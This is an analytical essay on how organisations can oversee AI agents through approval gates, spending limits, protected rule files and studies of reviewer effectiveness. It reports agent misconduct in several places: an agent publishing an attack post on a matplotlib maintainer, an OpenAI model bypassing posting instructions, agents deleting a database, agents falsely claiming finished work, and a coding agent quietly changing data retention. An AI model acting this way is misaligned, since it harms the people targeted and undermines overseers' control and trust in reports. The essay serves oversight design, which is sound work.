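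OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it, so the company could no longer choose whether to publish it. Six successive record submissions cite the method, including one from a model made by Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been harmed, and the contest arguably benefited.

The attack on Scott Shambaugh did more harm. He volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, then linked to it from the pull request.

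The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew it.

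The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator's usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". No one can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that the software was running by itself. This pattern does not rule out earlier instructions, and the programmer Willison (2026) notes that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do such things while staying in full control.

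If the operator's account is true, the agent kept a person informed, and that person told it to stop asking. Requiring agents to consult someone achieves little if nobody wants to answer.

### Whether every outgoing message needs a person

After such cases, a company might require a person to approve everything an agent sends to outsiders. The rule is simple, and it covers messages that nobody expected to matter. An approver who knew Cursor's login rules would have stopped Sam's email.

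If the shop sends 2,000 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to approve, approval takes almost 17 hours a day, nearly all of it spent on receipts and delivery updates. Thirty seconds is also too short to check whether an unfamiliar rule is real. An approver who did not know Cursor's login rules might well have believed the email, as the customers did.

The rule also misses commitments that don't look like messages. The change to the suppliers' list reached outsiders as a code deployment, and a purchase may be a single request from one program to another. A more workable rule is that someone with the authority to do so must first decide which kinds of commitment an agent may make and within what limits. The shop can then choose a control for each kind.

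### Limits, wording, delays and approvals

A spending limit caps the loss from a mistake if it covers the total as well as each payment. Suppose the shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to $100 and receives 200 requests a day. A fault that made the agent pay the maximum every time would cost $20,000 a day. If refunds normally total $4,000 a day, a daily cap of $6,000 would rarely block legitimate refunds and would keep the loss well below $20,000.

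Separate spending limits add up. Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2026), so someone with three tools can spend $4,500 a month. Uber's cap covers the cost of running the tools, but separate limits on what agents buy from outsiders would add up in the same way. A cap also has to count the whole obligation. A three-year subscription at $30 a month costs $1,080, but its first payment would fall under a $100 limit. A contract that costs nothing to sign can still oblige the company to provide years of support.

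Pre-approved wording limits what an agent can promise. A person approves a text with blanks for the name, the amount and the date, and the software fills them in from the order record. An agent that could state company rules only by quoting approved texts could not have invented Cursor's device limit. It could still choose the wrong text for a customer's situation. An approved text can also become false, as a promise of "within five days" would if the bank slowed down, so each text needs an owner who withdraws it when the facts change. Customers with unusual questions that no approved text answers have to wait for an employee.

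A delay before sending gives someone time to stop a message, but it has to happen inside the company's own system. Under the Act drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a message generally counts as sent once it leaves the sender's control, and the Act doesn't settle what happens if the sender then pulls it back. The delay helps only if something checks the queue. If the shop normally sends 20 refund refusals an hour, a fixed script could hold the queue and alert an employee when 400 appear. A strange sentence in a single email would probably go unnoticed. In a live chat, even a five-minute delay would annoy people.

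Approving each case takes the most time, but it is the only one of these controls that can handle a commitment nobody foresaw. The approver should see the exact text, the recipient and the amount, and each approval should cover a single message or payment. If the connection fails during a payment, the agent must check whether the money went through before trying again, or it may pay the customer twice.

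None of these controls works if the agent can bypass it. OpenAI's model had clear instructions about where to post, and each step on its own might have looked acceptable to an approver. OpenAI has since added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user decides.

### Applying the controls

A person doesn't need to approve each routine receipt, even though receipts can't be unsent and customers rely on them as proof of payment. Someone approves the template, and the software copies the amount from the payment record. Changes to the template deserve more care than any single receipt, since a wrong tax line would reach every customer.

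When a refund is above the usual limit, the main difficulty is timing. Suppose a customer asks an agent for $400 and the agent is allowed to pay only $100. A person has to approve the refund before the agent promises it. If approval comes just before the payment, the agent may already have told the customer that the money is on its way. Until someone decides, the agent should use approved wording, because even "a colleague will answer by tomorrow" commits a colleague to answering by then.

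A late security notice can harm customers. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, monitoring suggests that strangers can read customers' saved passwords. Customers who are told can change any of those passwords they also use elsewhere. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the leak is real, a false alarm would cost $10,000 in lost trust and support calls, and each hour's delay in a real case would do $3,000 of harm. Sending the notice immediately has an expected cost of $2,000 (20% of $10,000), while waiting has an expected cost of $2,400 an hour (80% of $3,000). Even if a person would always make the right decision, waiting for it is worthwhile only if it comes within 50 minutes.

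The shop can plan for this by approving a notice in advance that states only what monitoring can establish. The agent calls the employee on duty, who has 50 minutes to stop the notice. If nobody answers, the notice goes out. Meanwhile the agent can take the affected page offline, which the shop can easily reverse. The estimates are rough, but a manager can make them calmly on a weekday, which is likely to work better than deciding in the middle of the night.

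Removing an old interface is rarely urgent. If the shop wants to retire the suppliers' list, an agent can search the logs for programs that still use it, write to their owners and prepare examples of the new requests. Three months of logs could miss a program that runs once a year for the tax accounts. Short, announced outages would reveal some of the remaining users while the shop can still switch the interface back on, though they could miss the yearly program too.

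A person who knows the suppliers should choose the final date, because announcing it is a commitment. Bringing it forward would break suppliers' plans, and postponing it would annoy those who had hurried to meet it. She should first ask whether the interface has to be removed at all. An agent could probably write and maintain a small program that translates old requests into new ones, for much less than it would cost 300 suppliers to change their software.

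## Changes that alter an organisation's rules

A policy-sensitive change is one that alters a rule the organisation applies to people, data, money or its own controls, however small the code edit. In the shop's refund request, for example, the shortest edit changed the number of days a customer has to claim, which determines who gets money back. Engineers can easily mistake such a change for a technical detail, because the rule may look like any other number, default or line of instructions.

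| What the rule decides | A small edit that alters it | Who might own the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | temporary staff can open customers' addresses | head of security |
| What data the shop keeps | support chats stay for 365 days instead of 30 | privacy officer |
| Who pays what | delivery is free above $40 instead of $60 | head of finance |
| What content is allowed | product reviews that name a competitor no longer appear | head of customer service |
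| How an AI product behaves | the support chatbot stops mentioning refunds | head of customer service |
| Who may approve changes | an agent's approval counts as one of the two required | head of engineering |

Changes to approval rights deserve particular care, because anyone who can grant themselves approval can then change all the other rules.

### From 30 days to 365

Suppose a support employee at a shop asks a coding agent to let her see earlier conversations when a customer comes back. The agent finds that the shop deletes chats after 30 days, so it changes the limit in the settings file to 365. The employee never mentioned how long the shop should keep data, and she may not know that the shop deletes any.

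The tests pass, including one that creates a chat a day older than the limit and checks that the nightly program deletes it. That test reads the limit from the same settings file, so it would also pass if the limit were 36,500 days. After deployment, the program deletes nothing for 335 nights and reports no errors.

At 100 chats a day, the shop will eventually hold 36,500 chats instead of 3,000, so a thief who copied the database would get about twelve times as many. The privacy notice on the website still gives customers the old 30-day limit. Changing the number back would delete the extra chats but would not undo an earlier theft. An equally short edit in the opposite direction, from 365 days to 30, would delete 33,500 chats on the first night.

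An agent that renames a function in 400 files produces a far larger pull request but changes no rules. If a company had people review only large changes, they would check the renaming and never see the 365.

### Applying, interpreting and changing a rule

If the head of finance has set a 30-day refund limit, software that refuses a claim on day 31 is applying her rule. Moving the limit to 60 days changes the rule. Interpretation falls between applying a rule and changing it, and means choosing one meaning when the rule allows more than one. For example, the 30 days could start when the courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour or when the customer collects it. Because software applies the same interpretation to every case, a bad one has the same effect as a new rule.

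Citron argues in her 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process* that programmers routinely change rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to. Her main example is Colorado's system for deciding who qualified for public benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. The state took about two years to correct that rule, even though a newspaper had reported the problem. Citron calls Colorado a worst case but points out that errors with less obvious effects are more likely to stay hidden.

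Putting a lawyer on the team does not reliably prevent errors when law is turned into software. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which fifteen teams wrote programs to tell people how part of the US bankruptcy code applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Even the teams with a legal expert mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors.

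The study had few teams, and its computer scientists and legal experts were all students, so experienced staff might do better. It also involved no coding agents, which may misread rules less often or in different ways. But it suggests that an expert can sit beside the programmer and still miss what the code does. The head of finance would probably learn more from a list of ten sample customers and the answer each would get than from the code.

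She also needs to know which choices the agent made on her behalf. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that a description of how a program works does not show why the programmer chose one reading of a law. An agent could list each phrase it had to interpret, the readings it considered and the one it chose.

### The change to Grok's instructions

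Many of an AI product's rules are in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing a sentence there can alter the answers that millions of people get. In the two best-known cases, both from 2025, people made the changes, so the cases illustrate the kind of decision involved but don't show what happens when an agent makes it.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’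 Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. The company did not name the person or explain how the change got through. It promised to publish its prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier change, in February, that briefly stopped Grok from using results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making the edit without approval. One or two employees therefore bypassed xAI's review process twice in three months, which suggests that the process relied on employees choosing to follow it.

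Even a working gate would not settle what the rule should be. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a prompt change in July that told Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased. Users objected to that change too, but this time the reports attributed it to xAI itself. If someone with authority to decide for the company chose it, critics could dispute the choice but could not call it unauthorised.

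### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, went through the company's normal review, and OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

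The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal (a score used in training to make some answers more likely than others) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Someone who reviewed each change separately might have found nothing wrong.

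Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it. The company chose the favourable measurements over the testers' impressions and launched, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

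By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI had authorised this change, so stricter control over who can edit what would not have prevented it. The measurements were poor evidence because they recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The company in effect changed a rule about how its product treats people, though it never decided to and its written rule stayed the same.

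OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the measurements look good. This is sensible, but it will sometimes delay a good update. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out well, and one bad launch is not enough to judge how much weight their impressions deserve. When testers say that a model feels off, a company could take a few days to ask them for examples, collect similar conversations and compare how the old and new versions respond.

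The Sunday-night prompt edit was also a policy-sensitive change, and slow approval would have prolonged the harm. Companies that rely on prompts need a quick way to authorise emergency edits, with a fuller review the next morning.

### How a company can find these changes

The simplest method is to keep rules in a few protected files and make each rule's owner the code owner of its file. Any new retention limit would then need the privacy officer's approval, even if the pull request described it as a support improvement. The file that lists the owners needs protection too, or an agent could remove the privacy officer from the list and get the new limit approved without them.

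Protecting a rule in one place fails if the rule also exists in another. A programmer may have typed "30" directly into a second program, or an employee may be able to edit the live prompt without changing the stored copy. After Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included a sentence about not being afraid to offend people. Willison could not find that sentence in xAI's published prompt history. He recommends updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Within a company, a script could compare the live settings with the approved ones every few minutes and raise an alarm if they differ.

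Companies can also write rules in a form that software can check. Next to the retention limit, the shop could record who is responsible for it, its purpose and the longest period the privacy notice allows. A test comparing the limit with that maximum would have failed at 365, whereas the original test only confirmed that the program used whatever limit was set.

Meta checks changes earlier, while teams are developing a product. According to internal documents seen by NPR (2025), teams fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team must verify that it has met these requirements. Sherman, a Meta official quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, said the company had looked for parts of its decisions that people could write down in advance. For example,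 people write data deletion rules, and software applies them to a new product before a final human review.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) reports that Meta's AI now finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and detects possible problems before launch. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says this makes reviews faster and more accurate, though he is judging his own company's programme. A questionnaire depends on whoever answers it. If it asked whether a change collected new data, the support employee could truthfully answer no, because the shop would only be keeping old data for longer. Software that reads the edit itself would be a useful second check.

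### Sorting code by its regulatory effect

The Bank of Thailand already requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI to approve loans, open accounts or move money. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes extending this idea to agents that write the code behind such functions.

Kang's scheme describes each coding task by four properties: whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function ("strategic" functions), how close the code is to customers, how easily the bank can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data is. A fixed procedure then assigns the task to one of three tiers.

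| Tier | What the person does | Kang's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approves the approach before the agent writes code, then authorises deployment | changing the threshold for approving loans |
| 2 | approves deployment after the agent has written and tested the code | changing the transfer screen in the bank's app |
| 3 | watches for problems after automatic deployment | adding a field to an internal log |

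The procedure asks its questions in order and stops at the first match:

1. Code for a strategic function goes to tier 1.
2. Code that affects customers directly goes to tier 2, as does code that affects them indirectly if it involves personal data or is irreversible.
3. If the software is not confident in its answers about the task, the task goes to tier 1.
4. Code one step away from a strategic function goes to tier 1, and code connected to one less directly goes to tier 2.
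5. Everything else goes to tier 3.

Kang intends uncertainty to lead to more oversight, but the order of the steps can prevent this because the procedure assigns customer-facing code to tier 2 before considering confidence or connections. An internal tool that calls the loan approval function therefore gets tier 1, while a customer's screen that calls the same function gets only tier 2. This also conflicts with Kang's claim that raising any of the risks never lowers the level of oversight, at least when the two pieces of code have the same connections. Moving steps 3 and 4 ahead of step 2 would solve most of this problem but send more work to tier 1.

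The retention edit also shows a gap in the procedure, because its tier depends on how someone labels the nightly deletion program. If they label it "indirect", the program's personal data puts the edit in tier 2, but the equally reasonable label "internal" puts it in tier 3, where nobody has to approve it. Kang acknowledges that the procedure can misclassify a task when its information is confidently stated but wrong.

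Nobody has tested the scheme in production. Kang compared it with published regulations, but regulators haven't confirmed the comparison, and plans to consult five to eight practitioners. The claim that the scheme preserves 84–97% of agents' speed comes from a model with estimated inputs. In the central case, Kang assumes that 70% of tasks fall in tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% in tier 2 at 85%, and 10% in tier 1 at 55%. The weighted average is 91%, but a bank with more regulated code could have a much lower average.

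The scheme also lets a type of task move to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive deployments without a problem, if reviewers reject fewer than 5% of the changes and the compliance department agrees. Twenty deployments is a very small sample, which at 95% confidence rules out only a failure rate above about 14%. A decision to move loan threshold changes to a lower tier would therefore have to rest mostly on the compliance department's judgement.

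The most useful part of the proposal is that it starts from what the code governs instead of how long or difficult the edit is. A company could adopt this part without the tiers by listing the functions its regulators care about and protecting the files that control them.

### Rules that change without rule text

A list of files helps only if the rule appears in one of them. Some changes alter how an organisation treats people without changing any sentence or number that looks like a rule.

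A new default can alter an organisation's rules. If an agent redesigns a shop's sign-up form and ticks the newsletter box by default, far more new customers will probably receive the newsletter, because many people never change a default. The shop may have no written rule on who should get it.

Rankings can have a similar effect when people cannot deal with the whole list. Suppose that in January the shop receives more refund requests than its two employees can check. If the software lists the oldest first, everyone waits about equally long. If an agent re-sorts the list to show the largest first, a customer owed $8 may wait until February behind customers owed more, although the shop's rules still entitle them all to a refund.

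Removing an option from a software system can change an organisation's rules. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to recommend whether to detain or release people. The agency reconfigured the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert argues that US law may require public notice before an agency makes such a change, as it does for a written rule.

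Changing a software library can make an organisation subject to a rule set by someone else. An agent might replace the library that draws charts in the shop's phone app with a faster one. Customers would see no difference and every test would pass, but the new library's licence might require the shop to publish the app's source code, as some licences do when a company distributes a program containing the library. A script can check each new licence against a list approved by a lawyer and send the lawyer any that are not on it.

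Bug fixes are the hardest to classify. Suppose the shop's terms have always excluded opened boxes from refunds, but for three years a bug has kept the software from checking. An agent fixes the bug, and the shop starts refusing refunds to 30 customers a day. The agent has arguably only applied the existing written rule, but the rule that customers experienced has changed, and the head of finance might prefer to delete the exclusion.

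Some fixes do not raise such a question. In Colorado, the law already prohibited taking Medicaid away from cancer patients because of those income limits, and each day of delay could leave someone without treatment. An engineer needed to check that the correction worked, but nobody needed to decide whether the state should follow the law.

### Whether every change is policy

A critic could object that almost every product change sets a policy. Larger text helps people with poor eyesight, and putting the refund link at the bottom of the page means fewer customers find it. If a rule owner must approve every such choice, the company will again be reviewing almost every change.

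The objection is right about the effects, but they may not all deserve the same attention. For government systems, Talbert would apply rulemaking requirements only where officials must use the system for decisions about legally protected interests, its design restricts the lawful ways to reason about a case, and that design shapes the official record that courts review. Minor interface changes and adjusted thresholds would be exempt if they left both the outcomes and the ways officials can reason about a case largely unchanged.

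Most companies have no such record for courts to review, but they can adopt the same emphasis on outcomes. A workable limit is to involve the rule's owner when a change would noticeably alter access, data, money, permitted content, AI behaviour or approval rights, and no rule the owner has already approved determines what the new outcome should be. The owner decides in advance what counts as noticeable, except that any change to approval rights should count.

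To apply this limit, an agent can run last month's refund requests through the old and new versions and list the customers whose result would change. The head of finance needs to hear about a change that causes only twelve refusals, all for customers on one island, but not about a rounding fix that alters 40 refunds by a cent each. She should therefore set a threshold for the effect on any one customer as well as for the total effect.

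Replaying old requests cannot show how people will react to a new page. If the website manager moves the refund link to the bottom, the software will treat each request as before, but it may receive fewer of them. A gradual release would reveal such a drop. If requests fall from 200 a day to 140 as the new page reaches everyone, the head of finance should find out why. Otherwise the website manager could reduce refunds by hiding the link, without changing the limit, which she has no authority to change.

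## When an approval is a real decision

At the shop, a person now has to approve each deletion of old order data, each refund above the limit and each change to approval rights. The system can record an approval for any of these even when nobody has decided anything.

An approval is a real decision if the approver would have refused if there had been a good reason to. If she would have approved any request, she only completed a step in the process. The record looks the same in both cases, and where agents can submit approvals, the approval may not have come from a person. In the expected-loss test, someone who approves everything has a *d* of zero, so her review has no value.

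An approver's history isn't enough to tell whether she reviews changes carefully. Suppose an engineer has approved 500 changes in a row. If one change in 200 is harmful, there is an 8% chance that all 500 were sound, so she has probably let some harmful ones through. But if automated tests stop nearly all harmful changes before they reach her, a careful reviewer could easily have the same history. A lack of comments is just as ambiguous, as it was at the company that He and colleagues studied.

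### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. To reliably prevent a harm, a person must know about it and know what would prevent it (epistemic access), have the power to do that (causal power), be in a state to do it (self-control), and want to (fitting intentions).

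Suppose an engineer at the shop has been working for nine hours when, at 6:40 p.m., an agent sends this request: "Deploy orders build 418. All 212 tests passed." One of the build's changes deletes the notes that the two support employees used to type into orders.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide. The request doesn't mention the deletion. The engineer could find it by reading the code, but she couldn't learn from the code whether anyone still uses the notes or when the shop last restored a backup successfully. She would know enough if she realised that the notes might matter and that she can ask the support team in the morning.

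Causal power means being able to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, like a stop button that doesn't work. The engineer has a pseudo-option if the agent can send the same request to other engineers until one approves it, or if the deployment starts at 7 p.m. whatever she answers. An option can still be real if it is unattractive. Refusing may delay a launch and annoy her colleagues, but it would save the notes.

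Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, which includes paying attention for long enough. Exhaustion and dull work weaken it. If a job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective. A reliable agent makes attention harder to sustain, because after 40 faultless deployments the engineer has good reason to turn her attention elsewhere and may eventually stop checking altogether.

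Having fitting intentions means wanting to do what the role requires. If the engineer's manager judges her by how many features she releases this month, she has a reason to overlook a risk. Accountability can also discourage refusals. If she has to write a report whenever she refuses a deployment but not when she approves one, she may approve a build she doubts.

These conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. The list can help a company find what is missing from a gate, but it can't show that the gate works. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, an engineer who had no reasonable way to learn of the deletion isn't responsible for it, even though her name is on the approval. People's own sense of responsibility seems to work similarly.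 In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash when they had been given no meaningful choice.

### How well people detect faults

Governments have relied on human approval for years. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend it, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and compared the oversight functions they describe with research on what people can do. The vast majority of the research suggests that people cannot reliably perform any of these functions. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employees who use the algorithms. Green proposes that,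 before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

Reviewing software might be easier than making the decisions Green writes about, such as whether a judge should follow a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. An engineer can run a change on a copy of the system and see what happens, but a judge can't find out what the defendant would have done under a different ruling.

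Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people use that advantage. They had 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent, and recorded their gaze, clicks and heart rate variability. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automated checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

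Some participants who missed defects ran generic checks that had little to do with the task, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. These were short tasks in a study, so engineers who know a system well and have to answer for it may do better. They may also do worse after nine hours of work. In the company's process, though, the gate matters most for silent defects, because the automated checks already stop the visible ones.

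Irrelevant details can influence reviewers too. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A label saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a label said that the author was junior. When commenting was optional, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one. The study measured opinions of the code, not how many bugs people found, but it suggests that a request sent under a senior engineer's name may be judged more favorably than the same request from a junior one.

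### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. It treats reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as separate tasks, because an agent can delete a database or read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code.

| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| requiring approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
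| inspecting the lines that changed | 56% |
| requiring extra human review for high-risk changes | 50% |
| logging or auditing agents' actions | 20% |
| agreeing that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents' code | 69% |
| often approving at least one type of agent action without close review | 64% |

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often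 and how long people had used agents.

These figures are all self-reported by developers. A developer who reports requiring approval for risky actions may have a setting that enforces it or only a habit. The sample was not meant to be representative, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and possibly automated ones. Approving a familiar, harmless action without a close look can also be sensible.

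Data on how people actually supervise agents is harder to find. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That can work well when a mistake unfolds slowly, as when an agent misunderstands its task, but it would not have helped PocketOS, because an agent deleted its database in nine seconds.

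### Control without reading the code

If people can't keep up with the code, they might control software through its specification, its plan and tests of its behaviour. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone with no formal training in software engineering who had to work this way. She used coding agents to build and run a platform that handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking for a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

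The operator told an agent what feature she wanted and approved or revised its proposed approach before it wrote any code. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation. She tried the result in a private staging system and decided whether to put it into production. For difficult decisions, she could have models from several companies answer the same question independently. The agents had no access to production data, and they could propose lessons for future sessions but needed her approval to adopt them.

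This worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page did what she had asked for, but the clearest failures involved things that were hidden from her. Several monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so if 50 checks were due, ten never ran and the other 40 passed, it would show 100%. In the most serious case, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as a fault and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair, which disrupted the practice's operations.

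The operator's best defence was to check her own tests. She had specific failures recreated on purpose and confirmed that the matching test failed. Her checks also covered 69 of 84 items from public security standards that nobody had consulted when writing the checks. But covering an item doesn't guarantee that the check works, and the reviewing agents belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. One case without a comparison can't show that this method produces fewer defects. The operator also helped create both the platform and its controls, which may make the account too favourable.

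Another difficulty with the method is that people who don't write the code may not understand it well enough to know what to check. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited the files for them. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory.

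The students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate games, but they scored much lower on the questions. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did no better overall, because their weaker understanding roughly offset the advantage of their better code. The more careful students in the agent group, who accepted its edits file by file, averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let edits through by typing their next prompt. Even the careful students scored below the average of those who had used the chatbot. Each of these two subgroups of agent users had only six or seven students, and the careful ones knew more to begin with.

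The healthcare operator shows that someone can define and test visible behaviour without understanding the code. To control what she can't see, she has to know how it might fail. Someone who doesn't know that a backup can finish normally and still be impossible to restore won't think to test restoring it. The head of finance can judge a refund rule from ten sample customers, but the shop still needs an engineer who understands the database to decide what evidence a deletion requires.

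That engineer can probably tell when she doesn't understand a change. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students' sense of how well they understood their code roughly matched their scores. But she may approve the change anyway. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### What a good request looks like

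The request to deploy build 418 could be much better, and the first improvement would be to send the engineer fewer other requests that day. If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and a proper check takes five minutes, the checks take five hours. If the shop lets the agent read logs and run tests without asking, perhaps six requests remain, and checking them takes half an hour. Research on security warnings has found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true of agents' requests. Bundling 60 actions into one request would not help, because the engineer would have just as much to check.

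The request should state the consequence in plain words, such as "Permanently delete the staff notes on 41,000 orders" rather than "deploy build 418", so that the engineer has something to object to. A script, rather than the agent, should take the wording and the number from the command itself, because 41% of the surveyed developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A general warning will not be enough. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an insecure method. Warnings did not stop people from relying on it too much. Stating a specific consequence may work better, because a general warning doesn't identify what is wrong, but that needs testing.

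She also needs evidence from outside the code change, since the agent may have written both the code and its tests. The shop could run the deletion on a copy of the database and report that 312 of the notes contain information that the new "yes" or "no" field cannot hold. The engineer would then not have to think of the right check herself.

A second opinion from an AI system is a weaker form of evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. If the engineer gets such a review, she should perhaps form her own view before reading it. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a system's verdict early tend to notice whatever agrees with it.

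The engineer also needs time to refuse. Keeping the notes until tomorrow does no harm, so the request could wait until morning. Silence should never count as approval, and refusing should take no more effort than approving.

Finally, the agent should have no standing permission for high-risk actions. According to Wu and colleagues, many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. Suppose the engineer allows "database commands for this session" at 9 a.m. so that an agent can look up an order. At 6:40 p.m. the same permission could let the agent delete the notes without asking her. An approval for a deletion should cover one command on one set of records, and expire if either changes. Standing permission to look up orders would do little harm if the agent could only read them.

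A team should settle these permissions together. In the survey, differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much freedom people gave their agents, while differences between types of work, such as documentation and security, accounted for about 2%. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends extending an agent's authority one step at a time within a class of actions, without counting success in one class as evidence for another. Some actions would always need approval.

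### Testing whether the gate can refuse

A company can test an approval gate much as the healthcare operator tested her checks, by creating situations in which it ought to refuse. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change is still able to run, from an effective gate, where the decision controls what happens next. The shop could run these trials in staging, using requests that look like real ones:

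| Trial | What should happen | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| the engineer refuses a harmless deployment | it does not run, and the agent cannot get it approved elsewhere | her refusal is only advice |
| nobody answers | the deployment waits | silence counts as approval |
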